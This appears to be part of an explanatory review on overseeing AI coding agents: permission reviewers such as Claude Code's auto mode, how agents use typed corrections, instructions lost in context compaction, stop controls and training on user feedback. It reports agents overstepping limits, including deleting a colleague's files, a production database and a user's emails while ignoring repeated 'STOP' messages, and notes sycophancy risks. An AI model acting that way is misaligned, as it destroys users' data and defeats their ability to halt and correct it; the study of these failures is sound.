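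Who has the final say matters much more. Suppose every block became an ordinary permission prompt that the person could overrule. The testers approved 800 of the 937 commands that the reviewer blocked. If people answered the new prompts the same way, the prompts would stop only 137 dangerous commands, or 13%, and almost all of the reviewer's benefit would be lost. People would presumably look harder at a command that a reviewer had just flagged, but developers would need evidence of this before relying on it in a product.

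### How far to trust the comparison

Anthropic makes the reviewer and commissioned the study, although the vendor recorded the answers. The commands were clearly dangerous, and a reviewer with explicit rules against destructive actions should do best on those. The published results also omit how many harmless commands each side would have refused, and a reviewer that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Auto mode is far from blocking everything, since Anthropic's earlier article on building the feature reports that the reviewer wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions.

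The testers worked in an environment built for the study, so a deleted database would have done them no harm. They knew someone was evaluating them, but not on what. Some may have read more carefully because of this, while others may have assumed a study would contain no real danger and concentrated on the coding. A developer protecting a live system might catch more than 13.6%, but nobody has measured this.

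People caught more in a study without ties to a company that makes a reviewer. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked people from outside the software industry to supervise a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the user's request. The 34 people who decided on each action individually blocked 59.6% of those seven. Some of the seven were mild, such as phoning the airport to confirm a flight, which 30 of the 34 people allowed. Others were closer to the office case, such as permanently deleting an old work timesheet, which 12 allowed.

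Participants in Yan's study and in Hossain and colleagues' study got bad requests often, which gave them a reason to keep reading. Participants in Anthropic's study got one in a whole session, which is more realistic because dangerous commands are rare in ordinary work. But the studies also differed in their participants and tasks, so rarity may not explain the whole gap.

Anthropic also studied real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety pipeline had flagged for review, using only accounts that had agreed to the use of their data. A model graded the harm in each session. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. "Serious" here means at least as bad as deleting rows from a database that a live service depends on.

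These are shares of flagged sessions, and the flagging could produce the difference. Suppose 63 of every 100,000 sessions in each mode contained serious harm, and the pipeline caught them all. If it flagged a total of 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 auto mode sessions per 100,000, the shares would be 6.3% and 2.4%, even though the modes were equally safe. The pipeline might flag more auto mode sessions if, for instance, blocked attempts made a session more likely to be flagged. Users also chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. If auto mode users took on riskier jobs, the reviewer's true advantage could be larger than the figures suggest.

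Willison (2026), a software developer who comments on AI tools, accepts that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions. In a post also titled *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, he points to the 11% of commands that auto mode let through and asks for more independent confirmation, especially on prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads. He prefers to run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm.

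### A model for routine actions, a person for the rest

Until August 2026, Claude Code asked before running commands by default. On August 14, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on its individual and Team plans. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), the default has covered every plan since version 2.1.283, and in October Anthropic announced it for most of its other Claude apps. Cursor also gives new users an automated reviewer by default.

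Most of what Claude Code does never reaches the reviewer. Anthropic explains that the agent can read files and edit those inside the project without review. Shell commands, web requests and changes elsewhere go to the reviewer unless a narrow rule allows them. The reviewer first makes a quick yes-or-no decision that leans towards blocking. If that decision is to block, the reviewer reasons about the action before making a final decision.

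The reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations, which might persuade it to make a bad decision. It also doesn't see the results of earlier actions, which could contain hostile text. Without those results, it can't always tell where the agent got a file name or a job number. Cursor's reviewer, by contrast, can open a script to see what a command would run.

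When the reviewer blocks an action, the agent gets the reason and looks for a safer route. Claude Code returns to manual approval only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. For some actions, such as sending secrets to an outside service, the user can't override the block by approving the action, and has to leave auto mode or run the command by hand. These rules keep every block from becoming a prompt that a tired person can approve without thinking. Gomes and McPeak report that Cursor's reviewer blocks about 4% of the actions it checks, and that about 7% of chats are interrupted at least once. Anthropic says in *Running auto mode in production* that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the old default. With fewer prompts to read, people also have fewer chances to notice that the job is going wrong.

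An automated reviewer does much worse when the danger depends on something the user never wrote down. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested the reviewers in Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Qwen Code on tasks such as clearing out old files and cancelling jobs. Each task had a fixed set of things the agent was allowed to change. In one, a user asked the agent to delete old experiment files, and the reviewer approved the agent's proposal to delete some that belonged to a colleague.

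Across these tasks, Claude Code's reviewer approved 13 of 24 actions outside the permitted set, Qwen Code's approved 28 of 35, and Codex's approved 78 of 84. The reviewers also blocked some permitted actions, and statistical tests showed no reliable sign that they could tell permitted actions from the others. The samples are small and the decisions unstable. In repeat runs on the same 24 actions, Claude Code's reviewer approved 10 in one run and 16 in another.

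A stronger model didn't reliably help. In 132 of the 143 cases, the limit the agent broke wasn't in the request or in anything the agent had read, so even a perfect reader could not have found it. When Yang and colleagues added the limit to the request, the share of forbidden actions the reviewers approved fell from 67–92% to 8–26%. With the limits stated from the start, the agents proposed no forbidden actions in 384 new runs. However, the researchers took the wording from the answer key, and few users could state their limits so exactly.

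The office manager's request has the same gap, since a reviewer can't infer from "delete every file older than seven years" that disputed files must stay. Requiring the manager to approve each deletion would save a disputed file only if the manager recognised it in the approval prompt.

Anthropic found a related weakness in the reviewer, which missed 17% of 52 real actions that had gone beyond what the company's employees wanted. In most of the misses it examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user said as consent. For example, one user had asked the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change but had not said that it could overwrite the code's shared history. Anthropic wrote that switching to the reviewer is "arguably a regression" for a person who already approves every action carefully. It still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production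 infrastructure themselves.

That advice depends on people reading more carefully when they have fewer prompts, and there is little evidence that they do. Yan tested a version in which a model allowed eight of the 18 actions and passed ten to the person, including all seven that went too far. People were no stricter with fewer prompts. They approved 46.1% of those seven, compared with 40.3% when they had to decide on all 18 actions. A third version let people set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They chose "ask me" for 81% of their rules, so they still made most decisions when prompted, and this version blocked the least overreach of the three.

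For the few approval prompts that remain, *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests showing whether the person could undo the action. The office manager could then easily tell "delete permanently" from "move to the recycle bin" and would know to check the permanent deletion more carefully.

### What products use and what the law asks

Manual approval was still common in the spring of 2026. Wang, Li and Tian (2026) examined 59 research papers and 21 production systems, up to April, in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*. Of the 21 systems, 16 let users set boundaries such as permitted folders, 15 asked for approval during the job, and 14 accepted written policies. They found none that used a model to judge whether an action fitted the user's request, although researchers had published several designs for this.

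That zero is now misleading. Anthropic's data on real auto mode sessions begin in May, and by autumn Claude Code, Codex, Qwen Code and Cursor all had a model doing this job. The paper's argument for keeping people involved holds up better. Requests are imprecise, and only the user knows some of the missing facts, so a more capable model can't recover them. Yang and colleagues' results fit this argument well and also suggest that people contribute more by stating limits than by approving commands.

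Wang and colleagues add that permissions tend to grow. Each "always allow" widens what the agent may do, and only two of the systems they studied offered any way to narrow it again. They link this growth to an incident in July 2025, when during a development task an agent from the coding company Replit deleted a production database that its settings let it access.

In the European Union, human oversight will become a legal duty for AI systems that the AI Act classes as high-risk. Article 14 of the Act, in the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge must be able to:

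- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for malfunctions
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's output in place of one's own checking
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output
- intervene, or halt the system safely with a stop button or something similar

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, adopted in July 2026, set the current dates for Article 14. The article applies from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as remote biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI covered by the product rules in Annex I. An agent that tidies an office folder would probably fall outside both groups.

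Article 14 doesn't require a person to approve every action, and it sets no minimum share of errors that an overseer must catch. The testers' results show that giving people a chance to refuse can do little to stop dangerous actions, so a provider could meet the duty to keep overseers aware of automation bias and still have overseers who miss most of them. For remote biometric identification, the Act does require at least two competent people to separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police, migration, border and asylum authorities.

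## How does an agent use a correction within the same conversation?

When a person types a correction during a job, the harness adds it to the text the agent's model works from. The model's weights stay fixed, but its next actions differ because its input differs. This is in-context correction. *Wink* (Nanda, Maddila and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent's input as a growing list of user messages, reasoning, actions and results. The model uses that list and any new message to pick each action.

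Suppose the office agent has gone through 250 of the 400 files and deleted 90 when the manager types "keep the ones under dispute". The harness passes this message to the model when the current command finishes. The model's input now contains the original request, the record of 250 decisions and the manager's message. If all goes well, the agent looks up which clients are in dispute before it deletes anything else.

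The manager's message can't undo the deletion of the 90 files. Their names are still in the trace, so the agent could check them against the list of disputes, restore any that are in the recycle bin and tell the manager which ones are permanently lost. But the manager didn't explicitly ask for that, and an agent that spares only the disputed files among the remaining 150 has interpreted the message reasonably. A safer message would be "Keep the ones under dispute, and restore any you've deleted."

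### Learning without seeing the score

The manager's sentence doesn't specify how much each outcome is worth. Xu and colleagues make the same assumption in their theory of learning from language feedback. In each round, the agent takes an action and receives a sentence of feedback, but it never sees the reward, between 0 and 1, that the action earns. Its regret is the best possible reward minus the expected reward of its chosen action, added up over the rounds so far. The agent is learning if regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, because its average regret per round then shrinks towards zero.

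The agent can't see the reward it is pursuing, so it works with hypotheses. A hypothesis is a description of the problem that specifies how good every action is and what feedback to expect. In the office example, one hypothesis is that the manager wants to keep the files of clients who are contesting a bill. Another is that the manager wants to keep the files of clients who are suing.

The theory assumes that the agent can check its hypotheses against the feedback, that the feedback doesn't systematically mislead, and that the agent can work out from a hypothesis how good any action would be. The last assumption connects the feedback to the hidden reward, because once the feedback has ruled out some hypotheses, the agent can tell which actions look best under the rest.

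An agent can use a correction to rule out options. Suppose it is guessing a four-digit code, which has 10,000 possibilities, and tries 1234. If the reply is "wrong", 9,999 codes remain. If the reply is "the second and fourth digits are wrong", the first digit must be 1 and the third must be 3. The other two have nine options each, so 81 codes remain. If the agent then tries 1536 and learns that only the fourth digit is wrong, eight codes remain, because that digit can't be 4 or 6.

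| Reply to each wrong code | Most attempts a careful guesser needs |
|---|---|
| "Wrong" | 10,000 |
| The position of the first wrong digit | 37 |
| The positions of all the wrong digits | 10 |
| The right value for the first wrong digit | 5 |
| The whole code | 2 |

Nobody can count the possibilities like this for a real request, so Xu and colleagues use a measure called the transfer eluder dimension instead. It is roughly the length of the longest run of attempts in which the agent still can't predict each new attempt's reward from the earlier feedback. They prove that it is never larger than the equivalent measure for learning from scores, provided the feedback lets the agent tell apart any two hypotheses that differ in reward. In that case, learning from sentences is no harder than learning from scores, and it may be much easier.

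The HELiX algorithm keeps a set of hypotheses and discards those that fit the feedback clearly worse than the best-fitting one. If one action is best under every remaining hypothesis, HELiX takes it. Otherwise, it takes the action with the highest reward that any remaining hypothesis predicts. This optimistic choice tests the hypothesis behind it. If the prediction is right, the action is a good one, and if not, the feedback should count against the hypothesis.

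HELiX's regret over T rounds grows at most like T^(3/4) times the square root of the transfer eluder dimension, times a factor that depends on the number of distinct hypotheses. The bound on average regret per round therefore falls like 1/T^(1/4), so halving it takes 16 times as many rounds, or four times as many if the measure of fit has a more convenient mathematical form.

These guarantees apply to the theoretical algorithm. The implemented version prompts a language model to write several hypotheses, propose the best action for each, and score every action under every hypothesis. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it did better at Battleship and Minesweeper than prompting the same model to reason once and act. The guarantees depend on the quality of the hypotheses, and Xu and colleagues say it is uncertain how well language models can generate plausible ones from a history of feedback.

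A bigger obstacle in the office is that the theory assumes only what the agent has learned carries over from one round to the next. A wrong code just uses up one attempt at the lock, but acting on a wrong guess about a client file may delete it permanently. The agent should therefore set the doubtful files aside or ask, rather than test its most promising hypothesis by acting on it.

### Training a model to take correction

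Models don't always use good feedback. In *Improving Interactive In-Context Learning from Natural Language Feedback*, Klissarov, Cook and colleagues (2026) show Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash repeating its wrong answer to a hard differential equation after a precise correction. After a second correction, it gave the same answer, this time without any reasoning.

Reinforcement Learning with Language Feedback (RL2F) trains models to use corrections. A student model attempts a problem whose answer can be checked automatically. If the answer is wrong, a teacher model writes a hint and the student tries again. The teacher can see the reference solution or the results of hidden tests, and is instructed to guide the student without giving the answer away. The teacher doesn't have to be a stronger model, since the same model can fill the role when given the solution. In the researchers' checks, the teacher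 appeared to give the solution away in about 0.3% of cases.

The student earns a reward of 1 for a correct answer and nothing if it runs out of turns. It gets no reward for agreeing with the teacher or promising to do better. Training changes the student's weights before anyone uses the model. It is meant to teach the model a general ability to use hints, which then works in conversation while the weights stay fixed.

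Google DeepMind trained Gemini 2.5 Flash this way using only maths problems. With hints, the trained model nearly matched the much larger Gemini 2.5 Pro on HardMath2, a difficult maths benchmark. The table shows some of the percentage scores on other kinds of task. "Ordinary RL" is reinforcement learning on single attempts without hints.

| Task | Before training | Ordinary RL | RL2F |
|---|---|---|---|
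| Visual puzzles, with a teacher | 20.5 | 20.5 | 23.6 |
| Competitive programming, with a teacher | 33.3 | 32.8 | 37.0 |
| Language puzzles, with a teacher | 42.0 | 42.4 | 56.0 |
| Finding a way through a maze | 75.0 | 78.4 | 87.5 |
| Wordle | 56.7 | 57.4 | 59.0 |
| Decoding circuits | 17.9 | 31.9 | 26.4 |
| Editing code | 21.3 | 12.2 | 18.7 |

So the skill carries over, but unevenly. Two thirds of the total gain on the three tasks with a teacher came from the language puzzles. Klissarov and colleagues also tested RL2F on ten tasks without a teacher, and it beat both alternatives on seven. Performance on code editing, probably the closest of the ten to what coding agents do, got slightly worse.

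In a further experiment, the student also learned to predict the teacher's hints. It could then criticise and correct its own work without a teacher, and it did better that way than with a teacher who knew the answer.

RL2F's teacher always has the solution, so during training the agent nearly always does better by taking the hint seriously. The office manager has no solution to consult and may insist that a client's dispute is over when it isn't, in which case an agent that has learned to give way will delete the file. Klissarov and colleagues say their training may encourage sycophancy, which here means going along with a person who is wrong, but they leave the question for later work.

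### Do agents in use respond?

Wink, a system that Nanda and colleagues built at Meta, gives some idea of how well corrections work in everyday use. It watches coding agents as employees use them and inserts a written correction when an agent ignores instructions, gets stuck in a loop or keeps misusing a tool. A program, not a person, writes these corrections, and the employee doesn't see them. In a sample of about 43,000 sessions from before these interventions, Meta's classifiers found that agents had failed to follow instructions in 16% and made changes nobody had asked for in 6.6%.

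In sessions with one correction, 91% of the agents recovered, meaning the misbehaviour stopped and the work moved forward in the next 15 steps. In sessions with several corrections, 79% did. The researchers read a selection of the failures and found that the agent had ignored the correction in 37% of them.

The 91% recovery rate overstates the effect of the corrections. An agent that recovers after one correction doesn't need another, so the sessions with one correction are largely those in which it worked. Some agents would also have recovered without being corrected. A separate trial at Meta avoids both problems by comparing agents that received corrections with agents that Wink only watched. The trial found misbehaviour in 15.1% of checks on the corrected agents and 18.6% of checks on the others. Corrections therefore reduced the rate of misbehaviour by about a fifth, a much smaller improvement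 than "91% recovered" suggests.

### Guesses that later messages don't dislodge

People rarely say everything they want at the start, so an agent often has to revise its first guess as details come in. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, tested this by splitting complete instructions into pieces. In one problem, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour and wants 60, and the last piece adds that two melt every 15 minutes. A model that has already answered "three hours" must then change its answer to five, because Jay gains only 12 snowballs an hour.

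Laban and colleagues tested 15 models on six kinds of task, with a simulated user revealing at most one piece of the instruction per turn. Scores averaged 39% lower than when the models got the whole instruction at once. Splitting up the instruction explains little of the drop, because models that received all the pieces in a single message kept 95% of their performance. Harsh scoring doesn't explain it either. In the version they published in 2026, they point out that a model could answer after every piece and was credited with its best attempt.

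The models had mostly become less reliable rather than less capable. Their scores in the best tenth of runs fell by about 16%, while the gap between good and bad runs of the same conversation more than doubled. The timing of a model's first full answer seemed to matter a lot. On coding and maths tasks, conversations scored 30.9 on average when that answer came in the first fifth of the exchange, and 64.4 when it came in the last fifth. The researchers didn't control this timing, so some of the difference may reflect which problems invited an early answer.

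Models tended to patch their old answer instead of starting again, and their final answers were 20% to 300% longer than answers to the complete instruction given all at once. They also gave less weight to messages in the middle of the conversation. In one task the user handed over documents in batches, and by the eighth turn 20% of the models' citations were to the newest batch, compared with 8% each for the second and third.

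An office agent could go wrong in the same way. Suppose it measures a file's age from the day the file was opened and uses that to draw up a deletion list. The manager later explains that age should be measured from the last change. The agent may apply the new rule to the files it hasn't reached but leave the existing list unchanged.

Newer models do somewhat better. According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, Laban's team repeated the test in early 2026 and found that the loss had shrunk from 39% to 33%, with some models losing only 10% to 20% on Python tasks. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (Tack, Laban and Neville, 2026) then separated three kinds of change, using simulated users who revealed missing details, revised earlier details, or switched to a related task. The table gives GPT 5.5's accuracy, in percent, when each kind of change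 happened twice.

| What the user does | Maths | Database queries | Web search | Software repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| States everything at once | 99.0 | 80 | 65 | 86 |
| Reveals details late | 96.0 | 76 | 46 | 80 |
| Revises details | 97.0 | 77 | 61 | 90 |
| Switches task | 87.5 | 65 | 62 | 82 |
| All three | 80.5 | 71 | 57 | 80 |

"Keep the ones under dispute" adds or revises one detail without changing the task, and GPT 5.5 usually handled such corrections, except in web search, where details that arrived late lowered its score by 19 points. It had more trouble when the user changed the task, particularly when more changes followed. The software column covers only 50 problems, so the fall from 86 to 80 is a difference of three problems. An older model, GPT 5.1, scored 72% on those problems with complete instructions and zero when the user switched tasks, because it tended to use up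 its allowed tool calls searching through the code.

Researchers disagree about the cause. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) argues that the models are capable enough and that the problem is a mismatch between what users mean and what models take them to mean. In *Found in Conversation* (Chen, Wu and Leskovec, 2026), small models that learned from their own answers to complete instructions reached 92% to 100% of their single-message performance, which fits that view. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026), a study of systems that look up documents before answering, found the same kind of loss in most of them, but at least one model kept nearly all its accuracy.

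Repeating the request recovers some of the lost performance, but not all of it. In the original study, GPT-4o scored 93.0 when it received complete instructions and 59.1 when it received them piece by piece. Adding a final message that restated everything raised the piecemeal score to 76.6. Tack and colleagues raised GPT 5.5 from 65% to 75% on database queries with task switches by restating the full current request at every turn. When a conversation has gone wrong, The Decoder reports, the researchers recommend asking the model to summarise all the requests so far and starting a new conversation from that summary. An agent can also start again this way, but its folder will still contain any changes made during the first attempt.

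### Too narrow or too wide

An agent can accept a correction and still apply it to the wrong things. Klissarov and colleagues give an example in which a user answers a long explanation with "be concise". One model shortened the explanation. Another responded that it would keep future replies short, but left the explanation unchanged. The user had wanted the shorter explanation, but in another conversation the second interpretation could have been right.

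The manager's sentence is just as open to interpretation, and an agent could apply it too narrowly or too broadly without contradicting its wording. It might spare only the files with "dispute" in the name, or only those in the subfolder it is working on. It might also keep everything belonging to any client who has ever complained, or stop deleting files altogether.

*Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "side constraint" for an instruction that limits how the agent may carry out a task without changing the task itself. The constraint applies until the person changes it, withdraws it, or the situation it covers ends. Few people specify when that situation ends. A short phrase such as "for the rest of this job, including files you've already deleted" clarifies both how long the instruction lasts and whether it covers earlier work. It is hard to say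 how often agents misjudge scope, because Wink's category for unfollowed instructions includes both scope errors and outright disregard.

### Corrections lost in a summary

A long job can outgrow the model's context window. Most coding agents handle this with some form of context compaction: when the conversation nears the limit, the harness has a model summarise the work so far and replaces the conversation with that summary. If the summary leaves out the manager's correction, the agent continues as though the manager had never sent it.

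Wang and colleagues tested this with an email inbox. They told an agent running on gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, to suggest emails for deletion but not to act until the user said so. The agent deleted nothing before compaction in any of the 100 sessions. After compaction, it received a scripted message such as "continue" and deleted emails without approval in 30 of the sessions.

The summary had kept the instruction in only 25 of the 100 sessions. The agent deleted emails in 28 of the 75 sessions where the instruction was lost (37%) and in two of the 25 where it was kept (8%). When the user repeated the instruction right after compaction, the agent still deleted emails in 13 sessions. Losing the instruction therefore caused most of the deletions, but the agent sometimes deleted emails even with the instruction in its context.

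Across a larger set of tests, the summaries kept 17% of side constraints on average, and they lost more as conversations grew longer. In one set of agent sessions, summaries of conversations 10,000 tokens (pieces of words) long kept up to about 90% of the constraints. Summaries of conversations ten times as long kept far fewer, although the summaries were about the same length. Most of the summarising models were small or open, and the researchers had inserted many of the constraints into unrelated conversations, where they may have looked like stray remarks. But no method kept more than 28.6% of the 126 real constraints taken from reports of software problems.

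Stronger models lose rules too. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) gave frontier models long programming tasks with three rules against cheating. On average, about one rule was missing after the first compaction and about two after the tenth. In summaries of real coding sessions, instructions about how to work and what to leave alone disappeared about six times as often as descriptions of what to build.

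This loss barely affected test scores. For the two models with the largest context windows, compacting earlier and more often made no measurable difference to performance. Salle and colleagues explain that an agent can reread its files to see what it has built, but a rule that someone typed into the chat may exist nowhere else. A developer who checks only whether the task gets done won't notice the loss. In the office example, the agent can see from the folder which files it still has to go through, but not that some of them must stay.

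Wang and colleagues had the most success when they collected the constraints separately and attached them to every summary. This kept over 90% of the constraints without changing the model or the way it summarised. A person can do something similar by asking the agent to write a correction to a file and check the file before each deletion.

### An agent that didn't stop

The inbox experiment copies an incident from February 2026. Summer Yue, who works on AI safety and alignment at Meta, had asked an OpenClaw agent to suggest which emails in her inbox to archive or delete, but to take no action until she told it to. OpenClaw is an agent that people run on their own computers, in this case a Mac mini. The arrangement had worked for weeks on a test inbox (Fortune, 2026), but the agent began deleting emails when she used it on her real inbox.

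Willison (2026) reproduces Yue's account and describes her screenshot of the conversation. At 6:00 p.m. she asked the agent what it was doing. Over the next three minutes she wrote "Do not do that", then "Stop don't do anything", then "STOP OPENCLAW". The agent kept issuing commands to clear out old email. Yue couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to the Mac mini. She stopped the agent there by killing all the processes, according to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*.

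According to Yue, the real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and the summary lost her instruction. Wang and colleagues' experiment, which used the same summarising prompt as OpenClaw, shows that this can happen. Her explanation accounts for the first deletion but not the later ones, because once the agent had started deleting, she sent it clear messages to stop.

A possible reason appears in the screenshot, where one of the agent's commands carried the note "Keep looping until we clear everything old". If that command was a loop, the computer would have kept deleting without calling the model, so the model couldn't have acted on a message until the loop ended. It's also possible that the messages reached the model and it continued anyway. Yue's account doesn't show which happened.

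The agent's own explanation is weak evidence of whether the summary kept Yue's instruction. When she asked whether it remembered the instruction, it answered, "Yes, I remember. And I violated it." But her question had repeated the instruction, so the agent could have given that answer even if the instruction was missing from the summary.

### Stopping without asking the model

To work, a typed "stop" has to reach the model, which usually happens only between actions. The model then has to interpret it as applying to the whole job, not just the last command, prioritize it over a task that may be mostly complete, and propose no further action. Any of the failures described above can prevent this, and people usually type "stop" when something has already gone wrong with the agent.

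A stop control can avoid the chain because the model only proposes commands, and the harness runs them. If the harness refuses to run any more, the model can't start another deletion, whether or not it reads or understands the message. The control also has to end commands that are already running, or a loop like the one in Yue's screenshot could continue. If the agent works on other people's servers, the control should also cut off the agent's access, since a mail provider may still be processing a request that has left the computer.

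The person also has to be able to find the control. 3DTested reports that readers told Yue OpenClaw has a built-in response to a plain "stop" message. If they were right, the software would have handled that word without involving the model, but none of the messages in the screenshot was just "stop". Someone watching their email disappear is unlikely to remember the exact wording, so a button on the phone would have been better.

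A halt should last until the person lifts it. If it exists only as a message in the conversation, the next summary of that conversation may keep the instruction "clear out the old email" but omit "stop".

None of this replaces the typed correction, since no button can convey "keep the ones under dispute". The office manager needs to press stop first, before the agent removes more files, and then explain which ones to keep.

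## How can people's words be used to train the model?

Training a model on a person's correction makes the correction last beyond the conversation. But training adjusts the model's weights to raise or lower some number, so every method has to turn the person's words into numbers at some point. The methods differ in how much of the information in those words they discard.

Tayal and colleagues order training methods by how much they compress the language. The table uses a similar order for one case, in which the office agent proposes a list of files to delete and the manager replies "keep the ones under dispute".

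| Method | What the developer trains on | What remains of the manager's sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Preference comparison | Which of two lists the manager prefers | One choice |
| Satisfaction label | A grade for the list, inferred from the reply | The fact that the list had an error |
| Rewrite | A corrected list | Its effect on this list |
| Self-distillation | The original list, rescored by a model that has read the reply | Whatever the model understood |

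### From choices to a reward

Developers usually analyse people's choices between two answers with the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that each answer y to a prompt x has a score, r(x, y), and that the gap between two scores determines how often people prefer one answer to the other:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

If the scores are equal, people choose A half the time. If A leads by 1, they choose it 73% of the time, and if it leads by 3, they choose it 95% of the time.

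Nobody can observe these scores, so developers train a reward model to estimate them. This is typically a language model altered to output a single number instead of text. For each recorded choice, training reduces the loss

−log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected))

Suppose the manager prefers a deletion list that leaves out the disputed files, but the reward model scores that list 1 and the other list 2. The model therefore gives the manager's choice a probability of 27%, and the loss is 1.31. Training changes the weights to raise the chosen list's score and lower the other's. Swapping the two scores would reduce the loss to 0.31.

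The finished reward model can grade answers that no person has seen, and developers use it to train the policy, the model's rule for producing its next words or actions. The policy answers many prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely. The usual goal is to maximise the average of

r(x, y) − β × log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x))

Here π(y | x) is the probability that the policy gives to answer y, and π_ref is a frozen copy of the model from before this training. The subtracted term penalises the policy for drifting from that copy, and β sets the size of the penalty. Without the penalty, the policy could drift towards odd answers that the reward model scores highly only because nobody compared similar answers.

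Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), introduced in 2023, removes the separate reward model. The policy that best meets the goal above satisfies r(x, y) = β × log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) plus a constant, which is the same for every answer to a given prompt. The constant cancels when one answer's score is subtracted from another's, so developers can put the policy's own probabilities into the Bradley-Terry loss and train on the pairs directly.

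The list the manager preferred may also have been shorter or better laid out. Because the manager gives no reason for the choice, either method needs many pairs of lists to learn that disputes mattered. The lists in each pair must treat disputes differently, and their other differences must vary from pair to pair. A reward model also fits a single score to the judgments of people who may disagree.

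### Grading answers by the replies they get

Someone has to make these comparisons, whereas ordinary conversations already contain reactions. In *WILDREWARD*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on reactions in WildChat, a collection of more than a million conversations between people and ChatGPT. They first used a language model to sort 10,000 follow-up messages. About 82% expressed no explicit feedback, 17% were negative and 1% were positive. The researchers read a sample of the messages without explicit feedback and found that 86% were new requests unrelated to the previous answer.

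For training, they graded satisfaction from 1 (explicit rejection) to 4 (explicit satisfaction) and dropped the messages that remained neutral, which left about 186,000 examples. "Keep the ones under dispute" would probably get a 2, for error correction. The reward model takes the conversation and the answer as input, but not the user's reply, and estimates the probability that the grade is above 1, above 2 and above 3. Its score is one plus the sum of these probabilities. If they are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1, the score is 2.6.

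The larger of the two resulting reward models had mixed success against eight conventional ones trained on preference pairs. On the hardest part of RM-Bench, which tests whether a reward model prefers a correct answer to a more polished wrong one, it scored 69.7%, compared with 62.8% for the best conventional model. On RewardBench, a general test, seven of the eight conventional models beat it. Training on the same amount of data from ten times as many users gave better results.

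Users may complain when the model rightly refuses a harmful request, and a system that learns from complaints will count the refusal as a mistake. Peng and colleagues corrected 572 such labels, about 0.3% of the data. Without these corrections, the smaller model's accuracy on prompts that call for a refusal fell from 90.4% to 28.5%. Its accuracy on harmless prompts rose from 72.0% to 97.0% because it had learned to mark down refusals in general.

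### Training on a corrected answer

Training a model on a revised output uses more of what a person said. In 2022, Jérémy Scheurer and colleagues had people write comments on a model's summaries. The model used each comment to write several revised summaries, and the researchers trained it on the revision that best reflected the comment. The training example paired the original request with the revised summary, so the model learned to write the better version without needing a comment. Angelica Chen and colleagues described the same approach in *Learning from Natural Language Feedback* (2024). Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, replaced the human comments with a model's own criticism, based on written principles.

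These methods discard the comment after using it to produce the revision. Tayal and colleagues describe ALT, a later method from 2024 that keeps the comment in the training example so the model can learn how particular criticism should change an answer. They warn that a model trained to be this receptive may also follow incorrect criticism.

Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, applied rewriting to real conversations, an approach they call reinforcement learning from human interaction (RLHI). They also used WildChat, and classified 26.5% of all user messages as renewed attempts with feedback. This is a larger share than Peng and colleagues found, partly because they counted messages that clarified or refined a request. For each such message, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B rewrote the unsatisfactory answer based on the user's feedback. DPO then used the rewrite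 as the preferred answer and the original as the rejected one. The prompt also contained a persona, a short summary of the user's tastes drawn from their earlier conversations.

OpenAI's o3 compared the trained model's answers with ChatGPT's originals, judging as the user might. The model's win rate rose from 32.5% to 52.0%. But a version that wrote its new answers without seeing the user's comment or the old answer reached 46.3%. So about 14 of the 19.5 points gained came from the rest of the procedure, and the users' comments can account for fewer than six. One possible reason for this small contribution is that the users were commenting on ChatGPT's answers, which the researchers replaced with Llama's, so some complaints may not have fitted the answers they were paired with.

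RLHI also depended heavily on filtering. A reward model discarded rewrites that scored below the original, and other checks removed low-quality examples. In one comparison, the users' feedback improved the win rate by 23.4 points with filtering and by 2.5 points without it. Jin and colleagues found that real conversations contained harmful feedback and feedback that contradicted the user's earlier requests. For requests that drew no complaint, they used a second version of RLHI, in which a reward model given the persona picked the best and worst of 64 candidate answers.

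The team simulated users for difficult reasoning problems because no public dataset contained real users discussing them. The simulated users said only where a mistake was, such as "Step 3 seems incomplete or has an error". Training on rewrites prompted by these comments raised average accuracy on four reasoning benchmarks from 26.5% to 31.8%. This fits the earlier result that locating an error can help a lot even without a correction.

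### Rereading the answer with hindsight

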